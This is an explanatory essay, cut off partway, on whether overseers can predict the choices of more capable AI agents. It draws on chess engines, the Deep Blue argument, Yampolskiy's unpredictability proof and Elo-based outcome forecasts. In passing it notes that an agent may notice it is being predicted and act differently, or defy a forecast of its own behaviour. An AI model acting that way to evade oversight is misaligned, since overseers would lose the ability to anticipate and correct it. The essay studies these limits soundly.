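# Can overseers predict the choices of an agent more capable than themselves?

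## What it means to predict a more capable agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of some goal. It may play a game, write and run software, or handle a company's purchasing. Its overseer is the person, institution, or sometimes weaker AI system that decides whether to let it act. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a research field, argues that people need some idea of what a system will do to judge how far to rely on it, settle who is liable for foreseeable harm, and step in before the harm happens.

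According to the same paper, people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. This goal conflicts with wanting the agent to be predictable. An agent whose every move the overseer foresaw would still provide useful speed and labour, but it would add little else. The conflict grows with the capability gap, which is how much better the agent is than the overseer at a given kind of task.

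Chess shows the conflict on a small scale. Imagine a weak club player, rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who must decide whether to let the chess program Stockfish play a match for her club. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that the average rating on Lichess is 1525 and that computers have played better than any human since about 2005. The player would like to know what Stockfish will do, but if she could predict its moves, she could play as well as it does.

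### Vinge's unwritten story and Wiener's warning

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this difficulty when writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. *Singularity*, Olson's survey of Vinge's fiction, describes its hero as a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer has raised to the human level. The natural sequel would have followed the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar. In a reminiscence that the wiki entry *Vinge law* reproduces, he recalled how *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge advised other writers to keep characters with superhuman intelligence offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise.

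Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended the point from characters to history, arguing that writers can no longer extrapolate events once minds greater than ours drive them. He called a humanlike mind running a million times faster than ours "weakly" superhuman, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind, as ours does from a dog's. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would produce any human insight. Novelists can portray a weakly superhuman character by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, a trick that *Vinge law* credits to the writer Larry Niven. An overseer with enough time could in principle follow a merely fast agent in the same way.

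An overseer may not have enough time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had warned of this three decades earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, citing a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after the machine has finished its job, when criticism is useless.

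Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous learning program for checkers, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints a passage in which he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. The two men disagreed less about prediction than the exchange suggests, because Samuel's claim concerns where a program's aims come from. Wiener's warning required only that a programmer can supply every rule and aim and still be unable to list the moves that follow from them.

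Vinge drew a more sweeping conclusion in the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, where he called what would follow superhuman AI "fundamentally unintelligible" and compared explaining it to us with explaining the modern world to a goldfish. The club player understands Stockfish much better than a goldfish could understand the modern world. She cannot name its moves, but she knows a good deal about it, though how much depends on what she is trying to predict.

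### Four things one might predict

Action prediction, the most demanding kind of forecast, means predicting an agent's exact action, such as Stockfish putting its knight on f5 on move 14. A forecaster who could always do this would need no other kind of forecast, because the moves determine the result of the game and everything that leads to it. Action prediction is also the kind of forecast that fails most easily over a long stretch of play. A forecaster with a 35% chance of predicting each move correctly, independent of the other guesses, has less than a one in a billion chance of predicting 20 moves in a row.

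An outcome prediction specifies the result of an agent's choices but not the choices themselves. For example, the club player can be nearly certain that Stockfish will beat the visiting team's top player while having no idea how the game will go. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting outcomes. In one of its examples, a self-driving car is about to cross foggy mountains, and the passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely but can leave the choice of route to the car. However, a forecast of the overall result may omit details the overseer cares about. If the hall closes at ten, it matters whether Stockfish will win in 20 moves or in 90, and the forecast "Stockfish will win" doesn't include that.

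Some forecasts put a bound on behaviour, such as "Stockfish will never make an illegal move" or "Stockfish will never spend more than five minutes on one move". A bound doesn't specify which of the permitted actions the agent will take, but for many purposes the overseer doesn't need to know. Bounds are attractive because they can hold however clever the agent is. They are hard to establish because one breach in a million games is enough to refute a claim of "never". The overseer must also have thought of the behaviour to rule out.

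A rate is how often an event happens over many occasions. Someone could predict that Stockfish will crash in one game out of 100,000 without knowing which game, or that a chatbot will give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Whether that rate is reassuring depends on the number of occasions. A club that plays 50 games a year can ignore the risk of a crash, but a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would give dangerous advice about 100 times a day. A rate also applies to a particular mix of occasions. Stockfish's record against schoolchildren is weak evidence of how it would do against another engine.

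An overseer may find one agent much easier to predict than another with the same success rate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* imagines six self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so its owner knows when not to use it. Two others fail in no simple pattern. Similarly, a chess engine that mishandled every blocked position would be unreliable in those positions but perfectly predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms for autonomous systems, distinguishes predictability from reliability for this reason.

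### Capability is relative to a domain

An agent can be more capable than its observer in one domain and not in others. Stockfish is far better than the club player at chess but cannot do anything else. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but entirely containable off it, since the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

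A capability gap and uncontainability usually occur together, but Yudkowsky describes cases where one occurs without the other. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't surprise a human who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for the human to play perfectly too. Conversely, an agent can be less capable than the observer overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people seldom consider. For example, a weak chess program with an unusual style would surprise a club player on many moves and still lose. Surprising choices alone are therefore poor evidence that an agent is more capable than its observer.

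How well an overseer can predict a more capable agent depends on how much room the domain leaves for improvement. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a domain rich when searching with more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Rich domains are also more likely to contain rules that the observer does not know. The observer might then fail to recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it, which Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability. His example is someone in the eleventh century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner but, without the physics of later centuries, cannot tell that it would cool a house.

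Chess is an intermediate case. The club player knows all the rules, so Stockfish can't exploit one she has never heard of, but she may lack the ideas that make a move good. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) provides evidence that even the best players lack some of these ideas. It analysed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without human examples, and found features in its games that are absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating some of AlphaZero's concepts, and all four did better afterwards than at the start. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a capability gap can consist partly of knowledge that an overseer can learn.

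Stockfish's situation divides neatly into what is on the board and what is off it, because its only output is a chess move and it has no model of the hall, the opponent or the club. An agent that writes software and uses the internet has no comparable boundary. Yudkowsky similarly argues, using the example of a noughts-and-crosses player, that every game and every computer is part of the real world, and that a program able to act on that world would have options that the rules of the game do not list.

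### Surprise and calibration

Forecasts can be scored by how much the outcome surprises the forecaster. If she gave an event probability *p* and it happens, her surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0 bits if she was certain of the event, 1 bit if she gave it a probability of one half, and 2 bits if she gave it one quarter. Because the score is logarithmic, when the probabilities of successive moves multiply, the surprises add up over the game. Stating a bound means giving any breach of it probability zero, so a single breach is infinitely surprising.

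A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events she calls 35% likely, for example, happen about 35% of the time.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied how well chess engines predict human moves, using 10,000 Lichess games for each band of player ratings. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a guide to chess programs, reports that Stockfish's choice matched the human's in around 35% of positions for players at the 1100 level. Because agreement is the same in both directions, a club player of that strength who predicts Stockfish's move by naming the one she would make herself should also be right about 35% of the time. The match rate rose with the skill of the players, as one would expect if a smaller capability gap makes the engine easier to predict. The figure is only indicative, since the humans were playing fast games and the researchers had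 limited how far ahead Stockfish could search.

Suppose that every position offers 20 legal moves, as the starting position does, and that Stockfish plays the club player's favourite move 35% of the time. She could state her forecast in several ways.

| Her forecast | Surprise if Stockfish plays her favourite | Surprise if it plays another move | Average surprise per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on each of the 20 moves | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
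| 35% on her favourite, the rest spread evenly | 1.51 bits | 4.87 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 90% on her favourite, the rest spread evenly | 0.15 bits | 7.57 bits | 4.97 bits |

The forecast of 5% for every move is perfectly calibrated. Over 1,000 positions with 20 possible moves each, it makes 20,000 claims, and exactly 1,000 come true because Stockfish makes one move in each position. The same number would come true for any other player, even one that moved at random. The calibration comes from how the forecaster counted the moves, and the forecast contains no knowledge of Stockfish.

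The 35% forecast is calibrated too, and its average surprise is 0.62 bits per move lower than that of a forecast giving every legal move the same probability. This difference measures what the player knows about Stockfish's choices beyond the list of legal moves. The 90% forecast uses the same knowledge but overstates it. If she were right 90% of the time, her average surprise would be 0.89 bits, the entropy of her forecast (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*, as defined in TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning*). Her average is 4.97 bits, which is worse than if she had given every legal move the same probability.

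The same scale applies to outcomes. If the player gives Stockfish a 99.9% chance of winning and it wins, her surprise is about 0.001 bits for the whole game. With her 35% forecast of the moves, her surprise would have averaged 3.70 bits per move, or about 148 bits over a game of 40 moves.

### Ways of arriving at a forecast

An overseer can make such forecasts in several ways. She can try to copy the agent's reasoning and see which action it yields, or infer the result from the agent's goal and skill. She can study its design and ask what any agent built that way would do, as an AI system would have to when deciding whether to hand over to a successor it had built. She can extrapolate from a large sample of its behaviour. If the agent uses language, which Stockfish does not, she can ask it what it would do. She can also ask other people or AI models to guess. Whichever method she uses, the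 agent may notice that someone is predicting it and behave differently. Designers can try to build an agent that is easier to predict, though it would lose some ability. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the rivals.

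## Why exact prediction seems to require equal ability

The club player can be nearly certain that Stockfish will win and still predict only about a third of its moves. A well-known argument concludes that practice could let her predict the rest only if it also made her as good at chess as Stockfish. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that in 1997 became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match.

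### The Deep Blue argument

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* compresses the argument into one sentence. Written out, it has six steps:

1. Suppose a person could predict the exact move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. She can make any move that she can predict.
3. How well someone plays depends only on the moves they make.
4. So she could play at least as well as Deep Blue.
5. But she can't play as well as Deep Blue.
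6. So she can't predict its exact move in every position.

Vinge's Principle is the claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies it to Deep Blue's programmers, who gave up any chance of intuiting the program's moves when they made it superhuman. They still knew its goal because they had written the rule it used to compare moves.

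The steps work for chess because moving a piece takes no skill. They can fail for physical skills, since a spectator may foresee exactly where a robot will hit a tennis ball without being able to hit it there. But an agent that acts by writing text and issuing commands is like Deep Blue in this respect. Anyone can type what it types, so all of its skill lies in choosing what to type.

The conclusion rules out only perfect prediction. To see how accurate a weaker player's predictions could still be, suppose the club player plays a game by making whatever move she predicts Stockfish would make. Let *n* be the number of moves she makes, *e* the share she mispredicts, and *d* the average amount by which a misprediction lowers her chance of winning, assuming that Stockfish took over on the next move. Correct predictions don't lower her chance of winning, so the gap between Stockfish's chance of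 winning and hers is *n* × *e* × *d*.

If Stockfish would almost certainly win the game and she would almost certainly lose it, that gap is about 1, or 100 percentage points. If each misprediction lowers her chance of winning by 10 points, she must have got ten of 40 moves wrong and predicted 75% correctly. If each one lowers it by 50 points, two are enough to lose the game, and she could have predicted 95% correctly. Her weakness at chess therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on her accuracy, because she can lose by missing only a few important moves.

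Researchers have tried something close to this by training neural networks on Stockfish's choices and then letting them play. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports how often several such networks picked the same move as Stockfish 16 and their ratings in a tournament that included it.

| Share of Stockfish's moves matched | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| 22% | 1075 |
| 27% | 1186 |
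| 29% | 1078 |
| 32% | 1294 |
| 37% | 1467 |
| 40% | 1521 |
| 100% (Stockfish) | 2689 |

Better predictors were mostly better players, as the argument implies. The exception is the network at 27%, which looked further ahead before moving than the one at 29%. The last two rows also show that partial prediction can be worth very little. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1521 would score about one point per 800 games against a player rated 2689.

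The imitators get much stronger when trained on far more data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a network on 15 billion examples to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of possible moves. This training made the network strong enough to reach a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching ahead.

### Yampolskiy's proof

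In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the argument from chess to decisions in general, using a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

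Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a more capable system will take, even knowing its final goals. So a forecaster who is usually right, or who is always right about roughly what the system will do, does not contradict him. He says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and he accepts that people may foresee the overall result, such as who will win a game.

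The proof is short and relies heavily on the assumption that anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is, regardless of how long they took or what help they had. The definition of superintelligence also compares it only with single, unaided people, whereas an overseer may be a weaker AI system or a company with a large computer. The proof would still work if superintelligence were defined as smarter than those overseers too, but someone would then have to show that a given agent meets the stricter definition.

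Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. Evidence from chess engines doesn't fit this well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often pairs of engines chose the same move in positions from human games. Stockfish looking 15 half-moves ahead agreed with the strongest version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in 47% of positions. It agreed almost as often, in 45%, with a version of Stockfish that looked only one half-move ahead and played far worse. It agreed with an early, weak version of Leela in 23% of positions, so if it had used its own choices to predict that weaker engine's moves, it would usually have been wrong.

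Even if equal ability is necessary for exact prediction, it is not enough. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a network trained to predict Leela's moves could never get close to 100% accuracy. Leela chooses some moves at random during training games, and many positions have several best moves. An equally good player cannot know which of them Leela will pick.

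### Running a copy, or taking longer

The club player could predict Stockfish perfectly by installing it on her laptop. Given the same position, settings, random numbers and amount of searching, the copy will choose the same move. Arbital allows for this in its version of the argument, in which the programmers lose the ability to predict "without machine aid". Strictly speaking, the argument still holds, because a player who consults Stockfish does play as well as Stockfish. But an overseer rarely cares whether she could do the agent's job unaided. She can get action prediction from a copy if it gives her its next action before the original takes it.

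Using a copy to predict an agent is harder when the agent works in the open world. The copy must receive whatever the original will receive, including replies to its emails and the contents of web pages that may change. In chess, the club player can let the copy play both sides to the end of the game. An overseer using a copy to predict a purchasing agent would also have to simulate the agent's suppliers.

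A patient person could also do the copy's work by hand. A reader of the Arbital entry raised this objection, asking in what sense Deep Blue is better than people who could carry out all its steps on paper. The argument does compare players under a time limit. Without the limit, the supposed gap in ability is partly a gap in speed, as with Vinge's "weakly" superhuman mind. But working by hand would be impractically slow. If an engine examines a million positions a second and a person needs ten seconds for each, she would have to work nonstop for almost four months to follow one second of the engine's search.

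Extra time also helps only if she spends it following the agent's steps. If she uses it to look for the best move, she may find a better one than the agent did and so predict wrongly. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison, Stockfish looking 15 half-moves ahead chose the same move as Stockfish looking 11 ahead in only 69% of positions, even though the two share the same design.

### Knowing the move but not what it is for

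A perfect copy of the agent shows the overseer what the agent will do and nothing else. She sees that Stockfish will put its knight on f5, but she doesn't learn what the move will accomplish. She is in the same position as the person with the air-conditioner sketch in Yudkowsky's example.

The best-known case comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a five-game match against the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, astonished those watching. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. For those 100 moves, the commentators were in the position of an overseer with a perfect copy of the agent, because they knew exactly what the program had done but misjudged what would result.

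Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to Google Arts & Culture, this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo's designers had trained one of its networks on human experts' games to predict their moves. A spectator who used that network to forecast AlphaGo's moves, on the assumption that it would play like a strong human, would have had 13.3 bits of surprise at Move 37, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10,000.

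Move 37 is a weak test of the Deep Blue argument. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of human behaviour, and nobody used it to forecast AlphaGo. People also remember the move because it was so surprising, so it reveals little about how predictable AlphaGo's other moves were. The weaker player made a very surprising move too. Lee lost the match 4–1, but his move 78 won him the fourth game, and Google gives that move the same 1 in 10,000 chance.

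Looking inside the copy may not explain its choices either. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching. Its early layers encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play. An overseer tracing the computation would find fewer familiar ideas as she got closer to the move.

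### Limits that apply to every program

Some writers use mathematical results to argue that the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Yampolskiy cites three such results, which are sound but have little to do with a gap in capability between overseer and agent.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a short program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "it stops", the program loops for ever, and if the answer is "it runs for ever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. (An agent that can read a forecast of its own behaviour could defy it in the same way.)

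Rice's theorem extends this result from stopping to behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as printing a threat at some point, no checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. For example, a perfect checker for threats would solve the halting problem. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and prints a threat if P stops. Checking the new program for threats would then reveal whether P stops.

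The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls some processes computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to working out what they will do. Finding the state of such a process after a million steps takes about a million steps' worth of work. His examples include rows of black and white cells that change colour according to a simple rule.

These limits apply even when the program is simple. The program that contradicts its checker is only a few lines long, and a superintelligent checker would fail on it just as a human one would. The limits would therefore remain even if the overseer were far more capable than the agent.

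They also concern methods that must work for every program, whereas an overseer usually deals with a particular one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it completely, but he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Programmers can prove many properties of particular programs without running them. Running a program doesn't always settle whether it has a property, because one that hasn't stopped yet may still stop later. Rahwan and Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes in the earlier paper, therefore go too far when they write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it to be impossible to ensure certain properties of an algorithm without running it.

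A deadline removes the halting problem from most action prediction. If Stockfish must move within five minutes, an overseer can learn its move in that time by running a copy. The theorems matter more for bounds such as "this agent will never send money abroad", which cover an unlimited future and every input the agent might receive. Even then, a designer can sometimes guarantee the bound by giving the agent no means of sending money.

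Irreducibility would be the most serious of the three if it held for AI agents, because copying an agent would then be the only way to predict it exactly. Whether it holds for a given agent is an empirical question. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations reproduces much of Stockfish's judgement without searching, so much of that search must have a shortcut. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that one can predict the large-scale pattern of some irreducible processes by ignoring the fine detail.

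### Habits, mistakes and easy choices

The Deep Blue argument concerns the choices that make an agent better than its overseer. Agents also make choices out of habit, by mistake, or because only one option is sensible, and predicting those may take a different skill from choosing well.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg showed that predicting human chess moves is different from finding the best ones. They built Maia, a set of networks that share the basic design of the chess engine Leela, but trained each network on 12 million games between people of similar rating, from 1100 up to 1900. Versions of Stockfish, another engine, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Maia's results ranged from 46% to 52.9%. When Maia was allowed to search ahead for better moves, as a strong engine does, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

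Later models have improved on this by learning more about people. On a common set of test positions, the original Maia matches 51.6% of human moves and Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, matches 57.1%. Tuning a model to an individual player also helps. *Matilda* (2026) summarises earlier work in which tuning Maia this way added 4 to 5 percentage points, but it required at least 5,000 of the player's games, and about 1,000 gave no benefit.

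The people Maia predicts are weaker than the best engines, so it mainly tests the reverse of the Deep Blue argument, that a more capable player can predict a less capable one. Stockfish's poor showing suggests that ability alone isn't enough for that. One result bears more closely on the original argument, because the Maia network trained only on players rated around 1100 still matched at least 46% of the moves of players rated around 1900. The stronger players know things the network couldn't have learned from 1100-rated players, but nearly half of their moves didn't depend on that knowledge.

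The rate at which people make mistakes can also be predictable. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, gave a network like Maia-3 information about the players' clocks. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, the humans blundered on 11.6% of moves and the network on 11.4%. A matching network without clock information blundered on 9.5%. When the first network was given false readings that showed plenty of time left, its rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%. The improvement came from information about the player's circumstances and required no better understanding of chess.

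In those same time scrambles, the clock also raised the share of moves the network predicted exactly, but only from 56.6% to 59.1%.

An overseer might find similar regularities in a superhuman engine, such as that it plays worse when short of time. She could learn this from its results without being able to play as well. Predicting its individual mistakes would be harder, because she would have to distinguish them from good moves that look odd, such as Move 37, which commentators thought was a mistake.

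Less capable observers can predict a stronger agent's choice when the choice is easy. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model they tested became more accurate as the gap in quality between the best move and the second-best widened. When the opponent has just taken a piece and only one recapture makes sense, a club player can predict Stockfish's reply as reliably as a grandmaster can. Arbital accepts that the argument also fails for games as simple as tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly. Even there, an observer can be sure that two perfect players will draw without knowing where the first mark will go, because every opening square leads to a draw.

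An overseer often needs to predict only one choice, such as whether a purchasing agent will approve a particular invoice. If she predicts it correctly, she has matched the agent on that invoice, but the agent can still be more capable overall. The argument that exact prediction requires equal ability applies to such a forecast only if that choice depends on the agent's greater ability. If the invoice is a forgery that only the agent can detect, she can't reach the right answer by examining it herself. She would need some other basis for the forecast, such as the agent's record on many earlier forgeries.

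### Teaching grandmasters to choose AlphaZero's moves

If prediction requires ability, people should be able to predict an agent better by acquiring some of its ability. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide relevant evidence in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the AlphaZero study described earlier. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and the pattern fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

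The researchers then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a similar number of new puzzles built on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
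| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal to g5, then retreated to e3 after Black attacked it with a pawn. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. In one line that followed, AlphaZero could therefore sacrifice its queen and come out ahead. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would have lost. To predict the bishop's move for the right reason, the grandmaster would have needed to foresee the sacrifice.

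The low scores before teaching fit the Deep Blue argument, but they are weak evidence of how well grandmasters predict AlphaZero in general. The researchers picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the puzzles were unusually hard. It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions, the second set may have been easier, and the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves.

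The study also can't separate prediction from ability, because AlphaZero's move counted as the correct answer and so a single score measured both how well the grandmasters matched the program and how well they played. A direct test would ask people to bet on AlphaZero's next move and separately to choose their own, then check whether anyone could learn to predict well while still playing poorly. The study does suggest that teaching can close some of the gap, given access to the program's internals and pupils of world-championship standard, though even those pupils missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles after their lessons.

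## Predicting outcomes from an agent's goals and skill

A grandmaster who fails to predict half of AlphaZero's moves can still be sure of losing to it. This combination of uncertainty about an agent's actions and confidence about the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty. An overseer who can't reproduce an agent's reasoning can try to predict outcomes in the same way, by working out the agent's goals and how good it is at achieving them.

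### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates the idea with his belief that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. The belief is about how a game between them will end. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief. The belief doesn't help him predict their moves, because he is too weak a player to tell the two apart. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both.

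His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. Most forecasts start from the present and work forwards, but he can make this one without knowing where the journey begins.

### Two players with the same predicted moves

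Knowing that an agent is skilled helps an observer predict outcomes that her probabilities for its individual moves don't capture. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary computer player called RandomBlue. Suppose the club player estimates, for every position, the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities, so in any position her forecast for RandomBlue is identical to her forecast for Deep Blue. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, which has no chess knowledge beyond hers and often makes moves she thinks are poor.

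She should also react differently to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she gave a 1% chance, it must have rated that move above all the moves she thought were better, so she has probably overlooked something and is in a worse position than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the random draw has probably picked a blunder.

A simpler game illustrates this numerically. It has ten moves, each a choice between left and right. Only one option is correct on each move, and a player must choose correctly on all ten to win. The observer doesn't know which options are correct. One player flips a coin for every move, and the other is an expert who chooses correctly 99% of the time.

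| | Coin-flipper | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's probability for each option | 50% | 50% |
| Her surprise over the ten moves | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Chance that the player wins | 1 in 1,024 | 90.4% |
| Her surprise if the player wins | 10 bits | 0.15 bits |

The expert's moves look random to the observer because, as far as she knows, left and right are equally likely to be correct. She gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves in a game the same probability for either player. But she knows how the expert's moves relate to the correct answers, so she can be confident that each move will be correct without knowing whether it will be left or right.

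That knowledge also lets her learn from the expert. Before a move, she has one bit of uncertainty about which option is correct. Seeing the coin-flipper's choice doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but after seeing the expert's choice she can be 99% sure, which leaves 0.08 bits.

In chess, the observer is uncertain for a different reason. The rules determine which moves are best, and she could specify a calculation that would find them, but she doesn't have enough computing power to carry it out. Researchers usually call this logical uncertainty, or sometimes computational uncertainty.

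The expert's 90% chance of winning the ten-move game also depends on the game's length. With the same accuracy per move, the expert would win 67% of 40-move games and 37% of 100-move games, because a single mistake loses the game. A driver who takes a wrong turn, by contrast, can turn round. Outcome forecasts remain reliable over long stretches of activity mainly when the agent can notice and correct its mistakes.

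### Elo ratings

Chess players already use a method that predicts results without predicting moves. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters.

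| A's rating lead | A's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 600 | 97% |
| 800 | 99% |

The ratings come from results too. After each game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S* is A's actual score, *E*<sub>A</sub> is A's expected score, and *K* is a constant, often 20. A player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 had an expected score of 0.24, so with *K* = 20 they gain about 15 points. The calculation doesn't require understanding how either player thinks, and a player's rating would be the same if they had won the same games with completely different moves.

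An expected score differs from a chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A score of 50% could mean that A wins half the games or that every game is a draw. Ratings are also comparable only among players who have played each other or shared opponents, so the club player can't predict her score against Stockfish by subtracting her Lichess rating of 1100 from its rating of 2689 in a tournament of computer programs. And a single rating for each player can't represent a cycle in which A reliably beats B, B reliably beats C, and C reliably beats A.

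### What the method needs

To predict that he will reach the airport, Yudkowsky needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. More generally, an overseer needs to know what the agent's goal is, that the agent is competent to pursue it, and that the agent's choices can bring about the result in its environment.

Suppose someone has secretly paid the expert in the ten-move game to lose. The expert now makes a wrong choice 99% of the time and almost never wins. The observer's surprise at the moves is still ten bits, so the moves alone give her no warning, but her 90% forecast of a win is badly wrong. If she thought the expert equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, she should have forecast a 45% chance of a win. A mistake about the goal is more serious when the agent is skilled, since bribing the coin-flipper, who doesn't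 know which options are correct, would make no difference.

Even a sincere goal predicts little about the outcome if the agent lacks the competence to achieve it. An expert who chooses the right move 90% of the time wins only 35% of ten-move games if every move must be right. The agent also needs the right kind of competence, since a superb driver who has never seen the city might still miss the turn for the airport.

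Finally, suppose the referee ignores the moves and picks the winner at random. The expert then does no better than the coin-flipper. An opponent can similarly take away an agent's control over the outcome. Stockfish will almost certainly beat the club player, but against an equally strong engine its expected score is 50%, however well it plays.

### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing special about predicting a result without being able to predict the steps leading to it. One gave the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path off the bumpers but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom.

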